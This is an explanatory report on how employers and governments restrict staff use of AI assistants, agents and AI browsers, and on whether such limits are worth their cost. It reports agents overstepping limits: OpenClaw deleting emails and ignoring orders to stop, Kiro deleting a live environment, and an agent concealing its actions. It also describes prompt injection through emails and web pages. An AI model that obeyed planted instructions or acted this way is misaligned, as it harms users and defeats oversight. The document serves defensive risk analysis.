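Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap. The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) could mislead anyone counting incidents, as could the OECD entry on Grok. It classifies the breach as harm "caused by AI system exploitation", but the attacker used tokens stored by an AI company, and neither Vercel nor Context.ai describes any manipulation of a model.

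The number of articles about an incident is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. The AI Incident Database lists only one press report for the accident at Meta, an article in The Verge that draws on The Information. GeekWire notes that many outlets repeated the Financial Times story about AWS. Their articles added little independent evidence about what Kiro had done.

Early accounts of a breach can also change a great deal. The security company Trend Micro at first dated the start of the Vercel intrusion to around June 2024. It later revised its analysis, moving the start to about February 2026 and attributing it to the Lumma Stealer infection. An employer that relied on the first version might have spent weeks searching logs from before Context.ai released its office suite.

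## What employers and governments have restricted

Employers began restricting AI assistants in 2023, when the assistants could do little except answer questions. That spring Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan Chase limited its staff's use of ChatGPT, and Apple restricted both ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Employers mainly feared that secrets typed into a chatbot would end up on another company's servers, and perhaps in the training data of a future model.

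Samsung called its ban temporary and said it was working on a secure way for staff to use the tools. JPMorgan relaxed its limits in 2024, when it began giving staff an assistant that used OpenAI's models through a system the bank controlled. By then AI companies were also selling business accounts with a promise not to train on customers' data, which dealt with part of the original worry.

Newer restrictions deal more with what an assistant can open and do, because a rule against pasting secrets doesn't suit the assistants of 2026 very well. If a purchasing clerk has connected her mailbox to ChatGPT, it can retrieve a contract without her pasting anything.

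### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the technology research and advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. The firm's analysts advised heads of information security to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, Gartner defines an AI browser by two features. One is a sidebar that uses the developer's AI service to summarise, search or translate web pages. The other is the ability to navigate websites and complete tasks on its own, especially where the user is logged in. The report's examples were Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

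Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, also meets the definition, and that Google was rushing to add similar abilities to Chrome. An employer that took the advice literally might have had to block a browser already installed on its computers, or at least turn off its AI features. Xu doesn't seem to want that. He writes in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* that if Edge gained more agentic functions, it would be an attractive option for companies that already keep sensitive data with Microsoft.

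The definition also excludes an ordinary ChatGPT account with a Gmail connector, because that isn't a browser. The clerk's firm could follow Gartner's advice fully while her assistant continued to read email from strangers and her old contracts.

Gartner's reasons include most of the risks the clerk faces. The sidebar may send the contents of open tabs and the browsing history to the provider's cloud. A web page can plant instructions. The assistant may visit a phishing site, a fake page that collects passwords, and give away the employee's login, or it may make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists the less obvious worry that employees will have the browser complete their compulsory security training, which would harm the employer even though the assistant did what the employee asked.

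Xu adds that the default settings favour convenience over security, and that researchers found a critical flaw in Atlas within days of its launch. His article lists possible harms but does not estimate how often they happen. Such estimates were hard to make in late 2025, when the products were only months old, so the advice rests more on judgement than on measured losses.

### The exception

Gartner says companies that want to go ahead anyway should first review the security of the AI service behind the browser, and block the browser if the service fails. If it passes, Xu recommends a pilot with employees who understand AI well, on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. These employees should watch what the browser does and stop it if it behaves oddly. The company should turn off data retention, have users delete stored histories regularly, and decide whether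 the browser may connect to company email.

Techzine, a technology news site, reports that Gartner considers technical measures such as blocking email features insufficient to make AI browsers safe. Companies would also need extensive risk analysis, strict policies and continuous monitoring, and even then Gartner expects them to permit only a few uses.

Two people who sell technology to companies told TechNewsWorld that the review is impractical. Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI said that vendors won't let customers audit a model's inner workings. Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo said that terms of service may change and that customers can't realistically keep track. Companies can't audit the model, but they can still ask where their data goes, who else processes it and how long each party keeps it. They mostly have to trust the provider's answers, though, and HD Moore's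 fake secrets leaked even from requests marked for no data retention.

Reviewing the service also reveals little about planted instructions, so the limits on the pilot matter more here. If the clerk may use an AI browser only to look up suppliers, without logging in to anything, a planted instruction can't make the browser act in a mailbox or purchasing portal. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, would also restrict which sites the browser can reach, scan its downloads and apply strict controls against data loss.

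### How long the block should last

Gartner's report has "for now" in its title, but parts of it suggest a longer wait. Gartner expects it to take "years, not months" just to understand the risks, according to Thurrott. Gartner also thinks that anyone is unlikely to eliminate all of them, and that organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to block AI browsers for the longer term. Xu would keep the block until the tools mature and their makers have proven that their safeguards are robust, and then start with pilots.

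Xu doesn't specify what would count as proof. In August 2026, a security chief could have cited Claude Opus 5's perfect record in Anthropic's browser tests as a reason to start a pilot, or Zenity's successful attacks on five browser products that same month as a reason to wait. Both are good evidence, and Xu's condition provides no way to decide between them.

Gartner has repeated the advice at least once. *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), a Japanese translation of the Computer Weekly article that appeared in February, dates the original to January 2026. In April, Gartner (2026) published six steps for managing "AI agent sprawl", which include governing what information agents can reach, monitoring their behaviour, correcting those that exceed their scope and training staff. The steps concern agents in general, so a company could follow them and still block AI browsers, but they are based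 on the assumption that companies will keep using agents. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Only 13% of organisations think they have adequate governance for their agents.

In August 2026, SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* still cited Gartner's December warning and concluded, after Zenity's demonstrations, that using any AI browser is probably unwise. By then, however, OpenAI was retiring Atlas, one of Gartner's two examples. So an employer that had blocked only the Atlas download would need to check whether its block also covers the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app.

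Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported in Chrome, but the other browser makers said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't think them worth fixing. Some AI browsers may therefore meet Xu's condition well before others, and an employer that waits for all of them to mature could wait longer than necessary.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that anyone can download and run. It attracted a lot of attention in January 2026 as Clawdbot and was briefly called MoltBot before getting its present name. An employee can install it on a computer and connect it to email and other accounts. Administrators can limit the connectors in ChatGPT's business plans, but an employee who installs OpenClaw on their own decides what it can access.

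What OpenClaw can reach depends on the computer it runs on. Guy Pistone, chief executive of the software company Valere, worried that from a developer's machine it could get into the company's cloud services and its clients' sensitive information, including credit card details and code. He was also troubled that it's "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions", since a company that can't see what an agent did will struggle to investigate an accident or an attack.

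A Wired report, reposted on Slashdot as *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, described how three managers reacted. One was Jason Grad, who runs Massive, a 20-person company that provides internet proxy tools. He described his policy as "mitigate first, investigate second", and on 26 January he told his employees to keep Clawdbot off all company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. None of them had installed it yet.

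At Valere, an employee suggested OpenClaw on 29 January in a chat channel for new technology, and the company's president quickly replied that its use was strictly banned. The third manager, an executive at Meta, thought OpenClaw was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach. He warned his team that anyone who ran it on their usual work laptop could be fired.

Slashdot's headline presents this last order as a restriction by Meta, but the report describes only an instruction that one executive, who spoke anonymously, gave to his own team. It is unclear how many people the instruction covered or whether Meta had a rule for everyone else. At Massive and Valere, by contrast, company leaders imposed the limits.

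Early in 2026, other organisations restricted OpenClaw, including the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot, and Chinese authorities limited its use at state bodies. But on 8 May three Chinese government agencies issued a policy that sets safety principles for agents and promotes their adoption, according to Crowell & Moring. The policy supports a national strategy that aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030. Keeping one unvetted product out of government offices is compatible with that aim, and might help it by preventing an embarrassing leak.

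The wording of such a limit can matter. Wired reports that the Meta executive's order was about work laptops. An employee could obey it and still run OpenClaw at home with access to work email, unless another Meta rule forbade that. Grad's message covered both hardware and accounts, which makes more sense for an agent because the contracts in a mailbox are equally exposed whichever computer holds the access token. But his message also named Clawdbot, which was soon renamed. His 20 employees presumably understood what he meant, but a filter for only the old name might have missed the new one.

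Valere tested OpenClaw as well as banning it. About a week after the president's message, Pistone let the company's research team run the agent on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The team recommended limiting who can give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel before exposing the panel to the internet, since a stranger who could open it might take charge of the agent.

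Neither would stop indirect prompt injection, and the researchers wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". In their example, an attacker could email someone who uses OpenClaw to summarise messages, and the email would tell the agent to share copies of files from the computer. This is the same attack as the one on the clerk's inbox, except that the agent can reach the whole machine.

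Pistone then gave a team 60 days to work out whether OpenClaw could be made secure enough for business, and said Valere would give up on it otherwise. The review would have ended in about April 2026. A trial on an old computer is a sensible first step because the agent has little to leak or break. It can't show how the agent would behave with real clients' data and years of email, so Valere would have needed a second, riskier trial before letting its developers use it.

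### The Five Eyes guidance

Governments have mostly given advice. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It was the alliance's first joint guidance specifically on agents. The two US agencies were the National Security Agency and CISA (2026), the country's civilian cyber security agency.

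The guidance is voluntary and is meant for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The NSA says organisations using agents "are encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures. But some companies may eventually have to follow parts of it. The US defence department plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress told it to base them on existing documents as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring expect the guidance may be one of those documents.

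The agencies sort the risks into five groups, each with an invented example:

- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than it needs. A company lets a procurement agent into its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews the permissions again. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own identity is on every action.
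- **Design and configuration:** The system around the agent has weak checks or barriers. A customer support agent relies on permission decisions from when it started up. An attacker who has taken over its scheduling component uses those old decisions to manage customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- **Behaviour:** The agent does something its owner didn't intend. An insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs while it's there. The agent does both, which destroys the records of traffic into the network.
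- **Structure:** Agents that depend on each other spread errors. One agent invents an answer, others accept it as true, and one of them then picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can work out what went wrong. Several agents handle a payment together, the payment is wrong, and each agent's log shows only a fragment of the decision.

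The procurement example is similar to the clerk's situation, and the agencies call it a "confused deputy", the term David C uses for prompt injection. The agencies' examples are invented, so they show how harm could happen but not how often it does. Some have real counterparts. Amazon's coding tool Kiro used an engineer's broad permissions to delete a live environment, which is a privilege problem even though no attacker was involved.

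### Low-risk tasks only, or low-risk tasks first?

The agencies' central recommendation is never to grant agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". This applies the principle of least privilege to agents, and the document repeats it in its guidance for nearly every stage, from design to daily operation.

Their advice about which tasks to give agents is less consistent. In the introduction, they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, they tell organisations to deploy agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier ones can follow. A bank would keep agents away from customer records indefinitely if it followed the introduction, but could plan to give them access in stages if it followed the conclusion.

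The rest of the document fits the conclusion better. It recommends increasing an agent's access and independence gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. It also describes safeguards for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never to take any. The document probably means that an organisation should limit agents to low-risk work at first, and expand their use only when evidence from its own experience supports each further step.

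The agencies write that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for that by putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An employer can do all this while using agents, and the agencies do not tell organisations to wait until the technology is ready.

They are cautious because existing tests can give different results after small changes in wording, vary from one scenario to another, and capture only part of real conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". That may be a little strong, since tests have found large and repeatable differences between models. But a company can't look up a success rate for its own mailbox and mix of connectors. Standards weren't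 ready either. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agents in February 2026, and its guidance was still under development in May.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a firmer line on autonomy in a statement published on 24 July, which urged organisations to review the May guidance. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency wants an agent's autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. This comes close to making maturity a condition, but only for an agent's ability to act without a person.

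### What the guidance would have employers do

The agencies want companies to replace long-lived keys with credentials that expire when a job is complete. This would have made the Drift thefts harder by leaving a thief much less to steal. It would also rule out some convenient features. If the clerk's assistant starts whenever a new email arrives, some part of the system has to keep permission to open her mailbox all day.

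The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, planted text could mislead the agent into skipping approval for its next step. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that approval is a weak safeguard on its own, but the guidance tells organisations not to rely on any single mechanism.

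Written rules are even weaker if they exist only as instructions to the model. Crowell & Moring mention a technology company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions told it not to guess or run destructive commands. The agencies recommend "do-not-do" rules, but together with hard limits that the agent can't override. A company that never wants its agent to delete the contracts folder should say so in the instructions and also withhold permission to delete it.

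An ordinary employer couldn't carry out much of what the document recommends. For example, the document says agents should prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and operators should monitor an agent's internal reasoning. The clerk's firm rents its assistant from OpenAI, so it can ask about these measures but can't build them. It could take the document's simpler measures, such as keeping a list of approved tools, giving each agent only the access it needs and deciding in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong.

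For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering alternatives to agents, including getting rid of low-value work altogether. The clerk might not need an agent to sort her inbox if a few mail rules would move the newsletters out of the way, and unlike an agent, a mail rule can't follow instructions in a supplier's email.

### How the restrictions compare

| Restriction | What it restricts | For whom | What would end it |
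|---|---|---|---|
| Bans of 2023 | Chatbots, in order to protect confidential data | Staff at companies such as Samsung, Apple and JPMorgan | A secure way to use the tools, as at JPMorgan |
| Gartner's advice | A type of product, defined by two abilities | Companies in general, and for longer if their risk tolerance is low | Safer and more reliable browsers, with no set test |
| Limits on OpenClaw | One product, and at Massive its use with work accounts | Staff at Massive and Valere, one Meta executive's team, and others | At Valere, a successful 60-day review |
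| Five Eyes guidance | Broad access, and work that is sensitive or high-risk | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Gradual expansion as an organisation's evaluations support it |

Restrictions on specific products are the easiest to announce and enforce. Grad announced one in a single late-night message, and a company can stop its computers from installing a named program. But these restrictions go out of date quickly. Within a year of Gartner's report, OpenAI had retired Atlas as a separate product and put a browser inside its main app.

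A limit on an ability lasts longer than a limit on a product, because a rule against agents sending email without approval also applies to whatever product comes next. It takes more work to enforce, since the company has to keep checking what each product can do, and an update can add abilities to a browser staff already use. A limit on data still applies when both products and abilities change, but it depends on the company knowing which of its data is sensitive and where staff have put it. Customers' keys, for example, turned up in Salesforce support cases, where few companies would have thought to look.

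If the clerk's firm adopted these restrictions, each would affect her use of ChatGPT with Gmail differently. A rule from 2023 would stop her from pasting a contract into the chat, but the connector could still fetch the contract if the rule banned only pasting. Under Gartner's advice, she would lose her AI browser but keep the connector. A ban on OpenClaw would affect her only if she had installed it.

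The Five Eyes guidance doesn't ban any product, but it would probably change her setup the most. Under it, organisations should classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. The assistant could move newsletters to a folder without her approval, because she can move them back, but she would have to approve each message that gives a supplier a price. The hardest case is letting ChatGPT read her whole mailbox. Reading doesn't change anything, but it exposes years of quotes and contracts, which counts as broad access to sensitive data under the guidance. Her employer would have to find a way to give the assistant only part of her mail, or deny it access to the mailbox.

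## Whether restricting staff use is worth its cost

If the clerk's employer keeps ChatGPT out of her mailbox, she loses the time it would have saved her, and the firm avoids a leak that might never have happened. Samsung called its ban temporary and Gartner wrote "for now", so the case for restriction is usually a case for waiting. It has four premises:

1. The harm could be large and impossible to undo.
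2. Nobody knows how likely it is.
3. People are learning more about the risk.
4. Waiting costs little in the meantime.

The argument depends on all of them. For instance, a firm has no reason to wait for knowledge it won't get, or to give up a lot to avoid a loss it could easily repair.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can be the better choice even when going ahead looks profitable. Suppose the clerk's firm is thinking of uploading its archive of contracts to a new AI service. If the service is secure, this will be worth $300,000 to the firm. If it isn't, the contracts will leak and the firm will lose $200,000. The firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so uploading now has an expected value of:

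0.5 × $300,000 − 0.5 × $200,000 = $50,000

But a security review will settle the question in six months, and the delay would cost only $60,000 of the benefit. If the firm waits, it will upload the archive only after a favourable review:

0.5 × ($300,000 − $60,000) = $120,000

Economists call the extra $70,000 option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Waiting is worthwhile here unless the delay costs more than $200,000.

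This result depends on the firm being unable to take back a leaked contract. If it could withdraw the archive before anyone misused it, it could upload now and stop if the review went badly. The result also depends on the review answering the question. If the review didn't answer it, the firm would face the same gamble in six months and would have lost $60,000 of the benefit by waiting.

### Harm, likelihood and learning

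Leaks fit the first premise well, but some other harms don't. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to tidy her inbox. It deleted over 200 emails and ignored her orders to stop, because it had lost her safety instructions when it condensed its working memory. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. Mail services often keep deleted messages for a while, so a firm can sometimes repair this kind of damage. Letting an assistant look up suppliers in a browser with no accounts logged in carries even less risk of permanent harm, so the firm gains little by waiting to allow it.

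The size of the harm is harder to estimate. IBM put the average cost of a data breach in the Middle East at $8 million in 2026, according to The National. That average covers many kinds of breach, and one leaked contract could cost far less. IBM also found in 2025 that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Those organisations may have had weaker security in other ways, so shadow AI may not explain the whole difference.

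The second premise is true, but it favours waiting less than it seems to. Tests measure how often attacks succeed, and searches of the web and GitHub give minimum counts of planted instructions. Neither gives the chance that the clerk's firm will lose a contract this month. That chance could be high or very low, and an employer who treats every unknown risk as large would never adopt anything.

Evidence about these risks is improving, but not always in ways that help an employer decide whether to restrict staff use. Researchers now test assistants against attackers who adapt, but the models keep changing, so last year's results may not apply to this year's product. A firm that waits can learn from other people's tests and breaches, but it has to try an assistant to find out how well the assistant handles the firm's own purchasing work. If every employer waited, there would be fewer breaches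 to learn from.

### What an inbox assistant saves

The best evidence on what employers lose by waiting comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,137 workers, half of them chosen at random to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those offered Copilot spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, although many rarely used it. Workers who became regular users because they had access saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time the average worker had been spending on email.

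Copilot users probably finished documents somewhat faster too, but they spent as long in meetings as before and didn't write noticeably more documents, so it isn't clear what they did with the time they saved. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment and activity records make the result fairly convincing. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related paper covering over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, reports that users spent half an hour less reading email each week. The size of the saving therefore seems to depend on the sample and on what the researchers measured.

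British government trials relied on what staff reported. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who didn't have Copilot, and estimated that it saved users 19 minutes a day. It also reports a saving of 25 minutes for writing email alone, and it is unclear how the two figures fit together. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may already have been keener on the tool. In the Department for Business and Trade's 1,000-licence pilot, about 70% of participants were volunteers. Most users saved time, but the evaluation found no evidence that this had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World (2025).

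There is much less evidence about browsing assistants. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) compared people's searches during one week without an assistant's suggestions and two weeks with them. The average number of queries per session fell from 6.8 to 5.2. The same people took part in both phases, so practice may explain some of the improvement. An assistant that suggests searches is also very different from one that fills in forms on a supplier's website.

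Some employees would lose an accessibility aid as well as time. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes a technology expert with low vision who used Perplexity's Comet, and concludes that such browsers can reduce the effort of navigating the web. One case can't show how many people would benefit, but an employer planning to block AI browsers could reasonably make an exception for an employee who needs one because of a disability, perhaps on a separate account with no access to contracts.

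### Faster work and company results

More is known about programmers, who have used AI agents heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as in early 2025. Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, so the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of code changes by 1.46.

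Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

That growth matters to an employer considering a delay. Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI and 1.99 times after nine months. If this growth came from learning to use the tools, a firm that waits a year also delays that learning by a year, and loses more than the first few months' savings would suggest. But the models also improved during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. A firm that starts later may benefit from better models straight away.

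Faster work doesn't always produce better results for the company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers and estimated that AI tools increased their coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in online marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing code and launching products, held back the later stages. Similarly, the clerk's assistant might draft a question in seconds, but the supplier could still take a week to answer.

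*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found a similar gap. Of those who used AI in their own work, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. The figures are opinions, and top executives were heavily represented. The survey also covers every kind of AI, so it can't show how much profit a firm would lose by blocking one inbox assistant.

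The fourth premise therefore holds fairly well for a delay of a few months at an ordinary firm, which would mostly lose some staff time. It is weaker for a delay of several years and for employees who depend on the tools.

### Whether staff obey

A ban protects a firm only if staff follow it or the firm can enforce it. Surveys find plenty of shadow AI, but their questions differ. PagerDuty (2026) asked about tools that respondents believed their employer didn't permit. BlackFog (reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026) and Cybernews (reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*) asked about tools the employer hadn't approved. Lenovo asked about use without IT oversight (reported in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global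 study that covered breaches of the employer's policies.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT at large firms in four countries | Having used AI tools they believed company policy didn't permit | 66% |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the company hadn't formally approved | 59% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees | Using AI tools the employer hadn't approved | 49% |
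| 2025 global study | 48,000 people | Having used AI in ways that broke the employer's policies | 44% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers | Using AI without IT oversight | Up to a third |

Only PagerDuty's question comes close to measuring whether people disobey a ban. Even that question doesn't separate people who tried a forbidden chatbot once from people who use one every day, and some respondents may have been wrong about the policy. An unapproved tool isn't necessarily forbidden, because many employers have no rule about it. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) also reports that 44% of employees had broken AI policies, but that only 41% said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. If both figures cover the same people, some of them must have been thinking of other rules, such as a general ban on sharing client data.

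Both sponsors also benefit when employers worry about AI use they can't see, though that doesn't make their figures false. BlackFog is a security company, and PagerDuty sells AI-based software for managing a company's operations.

Managers may use unapproved AI more than other staff do. In a survey by TrustedTech, 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of other employees, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. The Cybernews figure for executives and senior managers was 93%. Managers often have access to the most sensitive files, so a ban that only junior staff obey could leave much of the risk in place.

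Security Magazine reports a survey in which 28% of respondents said they would use AI at work even if their employer banned it. Fewer might actually defy a ban than say they would. But punishment doesn't seem certain. Among PagerDuty's respondents who had used tools that might not have been allowed, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

### Do bans push staff towards riskier tools?

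Critics often claim that bans push staff towards tools the employer can't monitor, and there is some evidence of this. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers didn't allow generative AI. Some of those eight admitted using it secretly. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*, an article on the PagerDuty survey, reports that employees sometimes use personal devices to hide their AI use.

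Italy's brief block on ChatGPT in 2023 provides evidence on a larger scale. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Google searches rose for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, as did use of one way of connecting to Tor. Productivity also recovered fairly quickly, but *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

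An employer's ban might be harder to evade than the Italian block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), another paper on the block, points out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have evaded it mostly at home or on their own devices. The figures for VPN searches also cover all Italian internet users, most of whom weren't risking their jobs.

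Canale and Soulis also cite a model in which a ban leaves nearly as much risk as doing little. That result depends on assumptions about staff behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how staff actually behave. None of these sources compares similar firms with and without a ban. They show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many of them switch to a riskier tool because of a ban.

Monitoring can't detect every AI agent. Canale and Soulis built a free program that looks for agents on Windows computers and notifies the user when it finds one. In tests on one workstation, it detected all 12 of their artificial agents in most runs. But when an agent connected only occasionally, the program detected it in about one scan out of three, and it missed agents that ran very briefly.

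Employers have more control over connections to work accounts than over chatbot use. A clerk can photograph a contract with her phone and upload it to a personal ChatGPT account, and her employer may never know. But if the firm's Google administrator blocks unapproved apps, she can't simply give one access to her work mailbox. Vercel could have used the same kind of block to stop its employee from connecting Context.ai. Surveys of chatbot use therefore probably overstate how many employees could keep an assistant connected to their work email after a ban.

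### The dispute over Gartner's advice

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* accepts the risks Gartner listed but argues that blocking AI browsers is futile. Employees can paste a confidential document into a chatbot from any browser, and planted instructions can mislead agents in other software too. Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom already include AI features, so the article says employers should secure the agents instead of banning one kind of product.

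A defender of Gartner could reply that AI browsers are more dangerous than the other routes. An AI browser's sidebar may send the contents of every open tab, while an employee who pastes a document has chosen to share that document. The browser may also be able to act on any site where the employee is logged in, not just one service like a Gmail connector. Blocking AI browsers therefore still removes some risk, even if other routes stay open.

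An employer can limit Microsoft's AI without banning Microsoft, so the article's further claim that "you cannot ban Microsoft" doesn't rule out restrictions. For example, the full version of Copilot that the Department for Work and Pensions tested required a paid licence, and a firm can decide who gets one.

Security Boulevard predicts that a ban will "fail spectacularly" because users always find workarounds, but gives no figures on how many do. It recommends specialised AI security tools and names several companies that sell them. These tools may help, but a detector that misses some attacks can't replace limits on what the assistant can open. The article's warning against focusing on browsers alone is more persuasive, since an employer could block them all and still leave an agent connected to everyone's email.

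Adversa AI, which sells security testing, makes a similar case against banning OpenClaw. It expects staff to move to the next agent and says firms that refuse to experiment will fall behind. Its main example is an unnamed software start-up whose agent books three to five sales meetings a week for about $25 a month. Adversa doesn't say how many of those meetings led to a sale.

Adversa gives surprisingly cautious advice, telling firms to test OpenClaw in an isolated environment with invented data, fake credentials and no access to internal systems. Staff who followed that advice couldn't use the agent for their real work during the trial. Gartner's analyst, Xu, likewise recommends pilots without sensitive data for companies that want to go ahead. Adversa and Xu largely agree that an untested agent shouldn't read company email, and differ more over what to call the policy.

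### When a restriction pays for itself

An invented example shows how obedience and partial limits affect the decision. Suppose an assistant is worth $50,000 a month to a firm, and a breach would cost $5 million. If the assistant saves each employee 1.3 hours a week, or about 5.6 hours a month, and an hour of work is worth $40, the firm would need about 220 employees with the assistant to gain $50,000 a month.

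Let *q* be the extra chance of a breach each month because staff use the assistant. A restriction pays for itself if the breach costs it prevents are greater than the value it gives up:

*q* > value lost ÷ (share of risk removed × $5 million)

If everyone obeys a full ban, the firm loses $50,000 a month and removes all the added risk. The ban is worth its cost if *q* is above 1%.

If 40% of users secretly continue despite the ban, at double the risk, the firm keeps 40% of the assistant's value and loses $30,000 a month. The ban removes only 20% of the original risk, because 0.4 × 2 = 80% remains. It pays for itself only if *q* is above 3%.

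A partial limit might keep 80% of the value and remove 90% of the risk. It costs $10,000 a month and, if everyone obeys it, is worth that cost when *q* is above about 0.22%. The table also includes a case in which 10% of users ignore the limit, also at double the risk.

| Restriction | Monthly value lost | Risk removed | Pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban, obeyed by all | $50,000 | 100% | 1% |
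| Full ban, ignored by 40% | $30,000 | 20% | 3% |
| Partial limit, obeyed by all | $10,000 | 90% | 0.22% |
| Partial limit, ignored by 10% | $9,000 | 71% | 0.25% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption about secret use. If those who ignored the ban ran no extra risk, its threshold would stay at 1%, because the value lost and the risk removed would shrink in proportion. If half the users continued at double the risk, the ban would remove no risk. The sources on shadow AI don't establish either the 40% or the doubling, so an employer shouldn't treat them as typical.

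The partial limit does better than even a perfectly obeyed ban unless *q* is above 8%. At 8%, the remaining tenth of the risk costs $40,000 a month, which cancels out the value the firm has kept. A monthly risk of 8% means about a 63% chance of at least one breach within a year, which few firms would knowingly accept.

Nobody can look up *q*, but an employer can work out what different values would imply. If 1,000 similar firms used the assistant, about ten would suffer an extra breach each month if *q* were 1%, and about two if it were 0.22%. Firms often hide breaches, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't rule out either rate. But an employer needs much less confidence that the danger is high to justify a cheap limit than a full ban.

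The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $50,000. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a $5 million breach has good reason to be more cautious.

### Choosing a partial restriction

No study has shown that a particular restriction keeps 80% of the value and removes 90% of the risk. What each one achieves depends on the job. For the clerk, the main choices might work like this:

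| Restriction | What she could still do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Handle her email without AI | She secretly pastes a contract into a personal account |
| Approved tools only | Use ChatGPT with Gmail, if the firm has approved it | An email misleads ChatGPT, or a thief steals its token |
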